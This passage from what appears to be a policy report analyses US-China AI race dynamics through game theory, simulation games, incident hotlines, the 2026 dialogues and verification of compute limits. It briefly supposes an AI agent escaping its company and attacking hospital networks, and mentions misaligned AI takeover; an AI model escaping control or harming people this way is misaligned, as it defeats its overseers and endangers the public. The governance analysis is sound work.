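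The threat of retaliation also weakens when a country expects to win the race soon. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end, patient players can keep cooperating because each knows that if it cheats, the other will respond by racing. But AGI ends the game in this model, so a country that expects to win next round has little reason to fear punishment in later ones. This is a reason to build institutions early, but it depends on AGI arriving as a single decisive event. If AGI arrives gradually, and countries gain and lose many small leads along the way, retaliation stays useful for longer.

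### How changing one payoff changes the advice

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind, then revise them twice.

| Step in the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
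| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision lowers the payoff when both states race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that works as intended, and a war to stop a rival from getting AI first. Solving alignment would address only some of these. Others need laws, treaties or changes in society. A race leaves less time for such measures, and less time for researchers to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. This revision makes racing look worse but doesn't change the advice, because the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

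The second revision lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain the decisive strategic advantage that advocates of racing expect, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. They argue that a small lead may not be enough for that and that a large one would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leader's model weights, copy its methods more cheaply than it developed them, or attack its data centres. The leader might also lose control of its own systems. With the lower payoff, they conclude, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

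That result is weaker than it sounds, because with those payoffs restraint is as good as racing only for a state that is certain its rival will restrain. If the state is 90 per cent confident, restraint has an expected payoff of 2.7 and racing 2.8. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but the tie between racing alone and mutual restraint is part of that order. If racing alone were even slightly worse than mutual restraint, the game would be a stag hunt, and a state that was confident enough in its rival's restraint would do better to restrain too.

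Much of their argument concerns how one state can influence the other, which the table leaves out because it shows a one-off game in which both sides choose at once. They argue that a state that holds back eases its rival's fear and so makes the rival less likely to race, and that it can also use deterrence and offers of cooperation. Such influence is plausible between governments that watch each other for years, but much less so if the important projects are secret. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

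The payoffs also leave out the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. If a race carried enough risk of extinction, a state would rank both sides racing below restraining alone. If racing alone were still worth 4, the game would be chicken. If it were worth 3, restraint would do at least as well as racing whatever the rival did. Which game applies depends on how much extinction risk governments would accept to avoid coming second, a comparison they seldom make openly.

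People who disagree about AI races often disagree about whether both sides can share the prize. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong call "AI race" a misnomer because a race normally implies a prize that both sides can't enjoy at once, whereas many benefits of AI can be shared. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues instead that the danger is global but only the winner gains supremacy, so both powers rationally ignore the danger. The term "suicide region" describes this situation, in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the situation mathematically. Standard investment theory predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is great. Tan explains why states speed up instead by modelling a contest in which each tries to act before the other.

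The argument that states should ignore a shared danger works only if the danger exists whatever they do. This is roughly the case for a state whose rival is already racing hard. But when both are holding back, the first state to race creates the danger for itself and everyone else. This is why a large enough shared harm turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

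Root also finds that cooperation depends on shared danger, using a sequence of games between the United States and China. In the first, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes competition worse, including repeated play, which helps cooperation in many textbook games. Conditions for cooperation, in the form of nonproliferation, appear only in the last version, which includes risks that accumulate for everyone.

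The result therefore depends on the size of those accumulated risks, and Root calls the risks of AGI "not-yet-quantified". A government that accepts Root's reasoning but thinks the accumulated risks are small would have no reason to leave the earlier games, where sabotage is the expected outcome, and cooperate.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about a 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues, claims only that racing isn't always the dominant strategy and that self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence under particular conditions. With the payoffs at the start of this section, Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds in the stag hunt if each side is at least 50 per cent confident that the other will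 show restraint. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is better for the two states together, but restraint isn't rational for either until cheating carries a penalty. To persuade a sceptical government, an advocate has to show that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, or explain how cheating would be punished.

### Would more information or more speed help?

States that race because they are unsure of each other may not become safer by learning more about each other's AI. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which such knowledge can increase the danger. Each team has a capability drawn at random and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team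 gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so at maximum enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67 per cent, because the leader's safety level cannot exceed its lead without letting the other team cut its own precautions and overtake it. The average lead is a third, so the average safety level is also a third.

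These figures depend heavily on enmity. If each competitor values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the chance of disaster falls to zero without information and to about 42 per cent with it. More information still raises the risk, but hostility between competitors matters at least as much.

The finding is a reason for caution about some kinds of monitoring, but it isn't an argument against verifying agreements. The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are and cannot commit themselves to being careful. An inspector instead reports whether a state is keeping a promise. A public ranking of national AI capabilities, with no agreement attached, is much closer to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled.

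Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues almost the reverse in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. States that can't distinguish a defensive measure from an offensive one assume the worst and respond in kind. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the comparable period for AI.

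Kreps also expects AGI itself to help once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might play out, including how the other side would interpret them. She proposes that governments and companies run their own simulations with common formats and tests, rather than rely on a central UN system, which she considers unrealistic. If rivals' forecasts of a crisis roughly agreed, they would be less likely to go to war because they misread each other.

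Kreps's case is strongest where uncertainty is the main problem, as in a stag hunt, because a credible sign that one side is holding back can be enough to keep both from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would still race even if it knew exactly what its rival was doing. Kreps acknowledges that transparency can itself be a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may lose out if its rival hides its own. She hopes that states will take small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use.

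Her proposal combines speed with openness, but a race tends to make governments less open. She assumed that governments could see each other's benchmark results and scale of training, but a government hurrying to stay ahead has good reason to hide both. Openness might well calm a rivalry at any pace. Speed without it could make the ambiguous period shorter but more frightening. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and there is less to gain by hurrying.

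In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself creates danger, because competitors cut corners. As evidence, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. He grants that better testing methods explain part of the change. This evidence shows developers making their caution depend on that of other developers, though it comes from companies rather than governments.

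### What happened in simulation games

Since the payoffs are so uncertain, it would help to see how people behave when facing these choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game called *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players.

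Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among technologies. All teams commit before learning what the others have chosen, and they may keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The teams compete to build radically transformative AI, the most advanced kind in the game, and a team that deploys it must then roll to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own conditions for victory, but in some outcomes everybody loses.

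Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Negotiations that began late, when a breakthrough was close, mostly failed to satisfy both governments. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In almost all the games, facilitators offered teams the chance to delay deployment for safety reasons, but no team took it.

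Games that ended well nearly always involved coordination between states or companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the best prospects where teams recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and then agreed a treaty with strong verification. They also came to think it was often necessary to guarantee that each state could keep its own system of government, because a side that expected to lose its independence had little reason to accept defeat peacefully. The guarantee makes restraining alone less terrible, so a state can restrain with less confidence that others will too.

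These patterns fit the theory well, partly because the designers built similar assumptions into the game. They describe it as implicitly zero-sum and gave teams victory conditions that reward winning. Cheating under those rules is weak evidence that real governments face the same payoffs. Asking players in secret whether they would like to break a treaty may also suggest the idea to them. And players face no consequences for a broken promise once the session ends, while governments usually have to go on dealing with each other.

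Another weakness is that the findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report most patterns as "common" or "often" without a count. Their main purpose was to teach people about AI risk, not to run an experiment.

The players weren't typical of governments either. In at least 10 games, more than half worked in AI development or governance, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is unusually high. None of the in-person games took place in China. Teams playing the Chinese government seemed steadier and more careful about safety than teams playing the US government, but most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The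 players never delayed deployment, despite their worry about AI risk. Real leaders might be even less willing to delay if they worry less about that risk, but they might also be more cautious because people could actually die.

RAND's crisis exercises, run by Predd and colleagues, are better evidence of how officials might reason than of whether rivals keep their promises, because participants discuss how the United States should respond to a single crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. A better test would put matched groups through the same scenario many times, with and without an inspectorate, and count how often agreements held. It would also vary the benefit of racing alone, to see whether players responded to incentives or acted out the rivalry they expected.

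## Which functions are most needed when states compete?

Rivalry increases the need for international institutions, partly because governments that suspect each other may mistake accidents for attacks, but it also makes them harder to set up. For anything that requires rivals to open their laboratories or hand over their best systems, the added difficulty probably outweighs the added need. Joint development of frontier AI is close to hopeless while the United States restricts the chips that China can buy, and benefit sharing remains useful mainly as compensation for a state that agrees to hold back. Some more modest functions become more valuable: warning of incidents, explaining actions that a rival might misread, keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups, assessing risks together and doing some narrow kinds of safety research.

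### Warning of incidents

If an AI agent escaped from an American company and started breaking into hospital networks in China, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might retaliate if nobody told them it was an accident. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, proposes an emergency hotline for such cases. It would let the two governments share information quickly, work out who was responsible and sometimes coordinate a response. Chan thinks the hotline requires no broad trust between them.

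The other government still has to believe the warning, though, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so that claim alone is weak evidence. The warning becomes credible when it includes details an attacker would keep secret, such as the addresses the agent is working from, the flaw it exploits or a way to shut it down. Chinese defenders could check those details themselves. But the more of these details a warning includes, the more it might reveal about how capable the model is and which software flaws American agencies already knew about.

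A simple model shows when a government would send one. Let *r* be the chance that the rival would otherwise notice the incident and blame the sender, *b* the chance that it believes the warning, *L* the damage from retaliation, and *D* the cost of what the warning gives away. Sending it pays when

*r* × *b* × *L* > *D*

With invented values of 0.5 for *r*, 0.2 for *b* and 40 for *L*, the left side is 4. If the harm from disclosure is 6, the government stays silent. If *b*, the chance of being believed, rises to 0.5, the left side becomes 10 and the government sends the warning. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The main benefit of such a habit may be to raise *b*.

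In the model, a government does better to stay silent if its rival has only a 10 per cent chance of tracing the incident, even when the rival would certainly believe the warning. An incident channel therefore works better for accidents that would come to light anyway than for those a government thinks it can hide. The model leaves out one reason to speak up, which is that the government may need its rival's help to stop an agent that is harming both countries.

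### Preventing misread signals

Governments can also alarm each other even when there has been no accident. A very large training run or a cyber exercise may look like preparation for an attack, and a government can use the same channel to explain what it is doing. This requires little trust, but explaining a project gives the rival information about something it may not have known existed.

Military AI is the hardest case. No hotline would help once automated forces were exchanging fire, as in CFG's "Hot war" story. A rule that a person must approve each major strike would leave time for a call. But a state can gain speed by skipping that approval, and its rival can't easily tell whether a person approved a strike. The rule is therefore harder to sustain than an incident channel, where neither side gains much by cheating. Chan doubts that either country would currently accept binding limits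 on its military AI, although he thinks China's president, Xi Jinping, may want an official dialogue about it.

Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between China and the United States. It was probably easier to reach than a broader rule on military AI, because neither leader had much reason to let AI make that decision.

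### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups

Terrorists or criminals could target either government by using AI to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. If only one country restricts its models from helping with this, malicious users can turn to the other's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". He proposes nonbinding guidelines on what frontier models should refuse to do, and limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, including example prompts and the kinds of groups behind them.

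Each government needs little trust to take part, because doing so protects its own citizens. But a collection of prompts that nearly worked could help an attacker or show a rival's intelligence service which tricks the filters miss. The two sides could reduce this risk by sharing descriptions of tactics and withholding the most dangerous examples.

Asia Society thinks that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest place to start, since neither the United States nor China wants such capabilities to reach third parties. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists this misuse among its risks, and American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because each government suspects the other of carrying them out. The United States accuses China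 of cyber operations against its infrastructure, and officials who fear being hacked by the other side will be reluctant to share what they know about cyber defense.

Commercial interests also make cooperation harder. Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheap, open models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Anyone who holds an open model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, so a guideline about what models refuse may achieve little unless it also covers which models companies release. Under such a guideline, China would have to restrict a strategy that is working for its companies, and the shared interest in stopping terrorists might not persuade it to do so.

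### Shared assessment and safety research

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two governments could end up racing solely because they disagreed about the size of a shared danger. Joint scientific assessment can narrow the disagreement, and it reveals little secret information if the scientists work from published evidence. The United States and China both took part in the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which was published in May 2024 and involved 30 countries, the EU and the UN. But companies hold much of the best evidence, and a race gives them and their governments more reason to keep it private.

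Joint research carries more risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses the risks of cooperation in four research areas. Working together might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone or for the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Advancing dangerous capabilities | Exposing sensitive information | Openings for harm |
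|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely if they only confirm a claim already made | Details of chips and data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely, since they write down what everyone knows | Little, if they avoid detailed security practices | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
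| Infrastructure | Shared tools and compute can also speed up ordinary AI research | Possibly details of existing national systems | Backdoors and misuse of shared compute |
| Evaluations | Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities can also improve it | Knowledge of cyber or weapons threats | Access to models and test systems during joint exercises |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are best suited to cooperation between rival states. For example, developing a way to confirm how much compute a training run used doesn't usually make AI more capable, and both sides may trust a tool they helped build. To guard against hidden flaws, the researchers suggest working in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Whether such tools can satisfy bitter rivals is a separate technical question.

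They don't rule out the other two areas. Rivals could jointly test models for false or biased answers, for example, without discussing cyberweapons. The study compares the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later work, so the areas that look safest may not be the ones where cooperation would help most. Its ratings are also expert judgements, not based on measurements.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many safety techniques also make AI more capable or more useful. Training a model on human ratings can make it follow either democratic values or Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also help someone train it to do so. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, and these would be valuable to Chinese developers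 short of advanced chips. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and cooperate on risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

The two analyses agree about protocols. They disagree less about verification than they appear to, because RAND's examples come from training, evaluation and interpretability. A tool that confirms how much compute a data centre used would do little to improve anyone's model. Building it could still reveal details of the hardware, so the main risk is exposing secrets. Developing the tool openly and limiting what inspectors see could reduce that risk.

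RAND also compares safety technology to seat belts and brakes, which can lead people to drive faster. China might likewise use more AI in weapons if it could control the AI better. RAND draws on the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union but withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because it feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Americans gain from sharing AI safety technology with China if the main danger is an accident that spreads across borders, but they may lose if it is deliberate military use.

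RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques themselves eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. That is a good reason to withhold new training methods, but a weak reason to refuse to agree on what counts as an incident.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments tried several of these functions during 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The table separates what at least one government put in an official statement from what American officials said before or after each meeting.

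| Meeting | In official statements | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced an AI dialogue | US Treasury officials expected talks on security and threats from non-state groups |
| Washington, September | Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents | The US trade representative said there were no specific new AI developments |
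| Shenzhen, November | No known text on military AI | The US Treasury Secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions |

After the May summit, Beijing listed the dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society wrote about it in the summer. Both governments issued texts in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit. Both governments then referred to a "next" round or exchange in November.

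*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical announcements. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", because Trump prefers that term for AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what the governments would tell each other.

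Chinese accounts also went further than the announcement. According to Beijing's summary of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Two days later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to do so, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The White House passage on the dialogue contains no such commitment. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer played down the results.

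The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He was speaking before a summit, so his statement doesn't show that any exchange took place.

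After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and then that it covers "major military actions". The first phrase could include choosing targets for a single drone, while the second might include only the start of a large operation. AsiaOne quotes no written text of the agreement, and according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how it will work.

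By early December, the leaders and their officials had talked about AI several times and announced an incident channel. There seems to be no public report of either government using it. Perhaps nothing serious enough had happened, and ten weeks is a short trial, but the channel can't yet count as evidence that incident warnings work between rivals.

### Who would send a warning, and who would answer it?

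A channel can fail even when both presidents want it to work. In the earlier example, the American company must tell someone in government about the escaped agent. Officials must then judge whether the report is accurate, and someone with enough authority must approve sharing details about the model with a rival. In Beijing, whoever receives the message needs experts who can check it and access to the leaders who could order retaliation. A delay at any of these steps could make the warning useless.

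Asia Society argues that neither government is organised for this. Both often give authority to people who can't evaluate frontier models instead of to those who understand them best. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the government's largest pool of experts in testing frontier models, but it isn't a regulator, and its arrangements with AI companies are voluntary. The National Security Agency has more power and considerable technical skill, but Chinese officials may not want to confide in an intelligence agency. The Treasury has a leading role in the dialogue because the talks grew out of trade negotiations that Secretary Bessent leads, but it has few staff for the job.

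China's foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks, but it can't direct the internet regulator, the police or the army. The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes that doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. American officials have had little serious contact with these researchers, so the two groups most able to assess a warning may hardly know each other.

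The first official US-China dialogue on AI offers some evidence that technical expertise matters. It met in Geneva in May 2024 and didn't survive the change of American president. Asia Society says this was mainly because it was staffed by diplomats and White House officials, without institutions that had technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. Politics may be a simpler explanation, since a new administration might have dropped its predecessor's channel whoever ran it. Politics also affects technical agencies. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Expertise would probably make a channel more useful, but a president with no interest in the channel might still end it.

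A shared incident protocol would be an easy improvement. Bucknall and colleagues say that it should define an incident, specify what information goes to whom, and set how serious an event must be to require a report. The September announcements left these points open, and both their study and RAND's commentary describe this kind of work as relatively safe for rivals. The United States could learn from China, where all three regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting by January 2025.

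Agreeing on a protocol in advance also helps officials act quickly. Without an agreed list of facts to share, an official has to decide during an emergency whether a warning would reveal secrets, and will probably wait for permission. The list leaves officials with less to decide and less to fear from superiors.

### Broad bodies under rivalry

A hotline between Washington and Beijing leaves out every other government, although an escaped AI agent could start in Singapore or do most of its damage in Brazil. Broader institutions could include those countries, but competition between states limits what these institutions can do.

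The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI governance are both operating. The panel can continue while states compete because it doesn't restrain any of them. Its findings may be more useful to states without frontier AI than to the two leading powers, which can question their own companies. The Global Dialogue gives those other states a voice, but the leading powers are unlikely to resolve their competition there. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China at the AI summits of summer 2026. The divide was still visible in November, when Trump rejected global regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Each government can attend a UN meeting without accepting the other's view of what the UN should do.

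The network of AI safety and security institutes responds to competition by working mostly among friendly countries. Its members have run a joint trial of model testing with software from the British and Singaporean institutes, and the American and British institutes have tested models together before release. Bucknall and colleagues think it is risky for rivals to cooperate on evaluations, but close allies already share more sensitive information. However, the network can't reassure China, which was not among its founders. Its technical strength also depends partly on the US government. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the American member, to pause publication of its model evaluations, which would leave its partners with less public evidence to build on.

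China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, but Asia Society still described it as a proposal in mid-2026. Asia Society expects Beijing to steer AI governance towards this organisation, other Chinese initiatives and the UN. Such a body could benefit countries that want Chinese technology or a larger say in the rules. It would do less to ease competition with the United States, because Washington is unlikely to let a rival host the institution that judges its AI. If the United States and its allies stay out, the organisation might deepen the division between two sets of standards.

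A direct channel looks better than any of these bodies for warnings between the two leading powers, because only two governments have to agree and neither has to accept the other's plans for world governance. The United States and China could still publish their incident protocol for other countries to adopt. A third country that discovered an escaped AI agent would then know what to report, even if it was not part of the channel.

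### Is dialogue between rivals only talk?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it commits nobody. Sceptics can say that most of the diplomacy of 2026 was cheap talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Neither government accepted a published limit on its frontier AI.

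The objection holds even if the race is a stag hunt. Under the payoffs used earlier for that game, a state that intends to race gets 4 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival also races. It therefore wants the rival to restrain and has a strong incentive to promise restraint itself. A sincere state would make the same promise, so the rival cannot tell from the promise alone whether the state will race.

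Dialogue might also do harm if governments use it as an excuse for delay or as a way to gain an advantage. Officials could point to future talks when their own citizens demand rules now. Some Chinese researchers say that a proper safety assessment requires access to the models, and people in Washington may see this as an attempt to obtain American technology.

Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reply to the charge that dialogue only benefits Beijing by saying that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. However, the *Racing to the Precipice* model suggests that talks could make a race more dangerous if they mainly reveal who is ahead, so talks about accidents and safeguards are safer.

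The most useful functions don't depend on promises of restraint. A warning that contains checkable details can help the receiver even if both countries keep racing. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement. In her view, it would be enough for them to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. That would make it easier for lower-level officials to meet and work out details without looking disloyal. RAND's history of permissive action links also suggests that such meetings help. Earlier contact between experts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate, while its absence hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

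There is little sign so far that the dialogue has replaced stronger measures. Trump said he resisted new guardrails in September to preserve the American lead, and he would presumably have resisted them without a dialogue too. If a government began citing the talks as a reason to postpone safety rules, the talks could become worse than having none.

Observers can look for steps that require a government to give something up or that are hard to fake. Each side could name an office that can be reached at any hour, agree on a definition of an incident, and hold a drill with the other's technical experts. One real warning, sent early enough to help and with details the receiver could confirm, would be stronger evidence than another summit announcement.

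## Can rivals check that an AI agreement is being kept?

To check another country's promise not to train more powerful AI models, a government has to establish that no such training is happening anywhere in that country. This is harder than checking a warning about an escaped AI agent, which it can do by looking for the agent. Allies may accept such a promise largely on trust, but rivals that would gain by cheating can't trust each other in this way. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, when the only penalty for cheating was the collapse of the agreement, the agreement held only if inspectors caught at least two thirds of violations. In a competitive future, rivals can therefore agree to limit AI development only if they can verify compliance well enough. Otherwise, their cooperation is limited to measures such as hotlines and joint reports. Rivals need inspections most, but they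 also have the strongest reasons to refuse them, because the other side's inspectors may be spies.

### The transparency dilemma

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so rarely agree to limit arms that are expensive for everyone. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors would also learn where the country is weak.

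An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If *T* is the least monitoring that deters cheating and *S* is the most that the inspected state can safely allow, an agreement is possible only when

*T* ≤ *S*

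*T* is higher when cheating would quickly bring a large advantage, or when the forbidden activity is small, spread over many sites or hard to tell from ordinary business. *S* is lower when the inspected sites hold other secrets. If a state's own spies and satellites already provide enough monitoring, no inspector has to enter, so the conflict disappears. The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

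Suppose two states agree to limit the size of AI training runs. Using the same invented payoffs as the earlier game, the inspecting state gets 5 points while the agreement lasts and 2 if both race. Once the secrets it has learned from inspections are worth more to it in a race than the 3-point difference, it does better by quitting.

| What inspectors may do | Chance of catching a violation | Value of the secrets they learn |
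|---|---|---|
| Look at data centres from outside | 20% | 0 |
| Go in and read the power meters | 50% | 1 |
| Examine code and training records | 90% | 6 |
| Run agreed tests on a sealed computer that reports only "pass" or "fail" | 75% | 2 |

Outside observation and power meters catch too few violations, and examining the code reveals too much, so without the sealed computer the two states would not reach an agreement, although both want one. A better tool can therefore make a deal possible even if the states trust each other no more than before.

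Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several arms races. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits required, because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because its government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. As a result, the inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003.

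The theory fits AI less well in one respect. It treats arming as a cost, so a deal to stop it always leaves savings to share, but AI development also earns money, and a government that expects to win the race may see nothing to save. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both states have to be open to a deal before they can work out how to enforce it. Hostility alone doesn't rule that out. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. But better verification only helps governments that already have a reason to hold back, such as fear of a shared disaster.

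### What could be checked, and how

By these standards, AI is partly easy and partly very hard to monitor. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in large buildings with a large power supply, which are difficult to hide. But the same buildings serve ordinary customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, which affects almost all technology, of how states can limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. The buildings also hold the model weights and training methods that rivals would most like to steal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, without special tools, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

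Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider agreements that cover thousands of AI chips running for months. States would declare their data centres and what they use them for, and inspectors would then check four claims:

- The declared computing work took place as described.
- That work obeys the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
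- The state has no undeclared data centres or large collections of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will violate the claim that inspectors are least able to check. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations of the first three claims but find only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the whole system has roughly a 20 per cent chance of catching a careful cheat. But inspectors can use several methods to check the same claim, and three independent methods that each catch 40 per cent of violations would together catch 78 per cent.

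Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent methods: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each method could cover all four claims if states fully developed it. They base this judgement on published research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews, not trials, and many of the devices don't exist yet.

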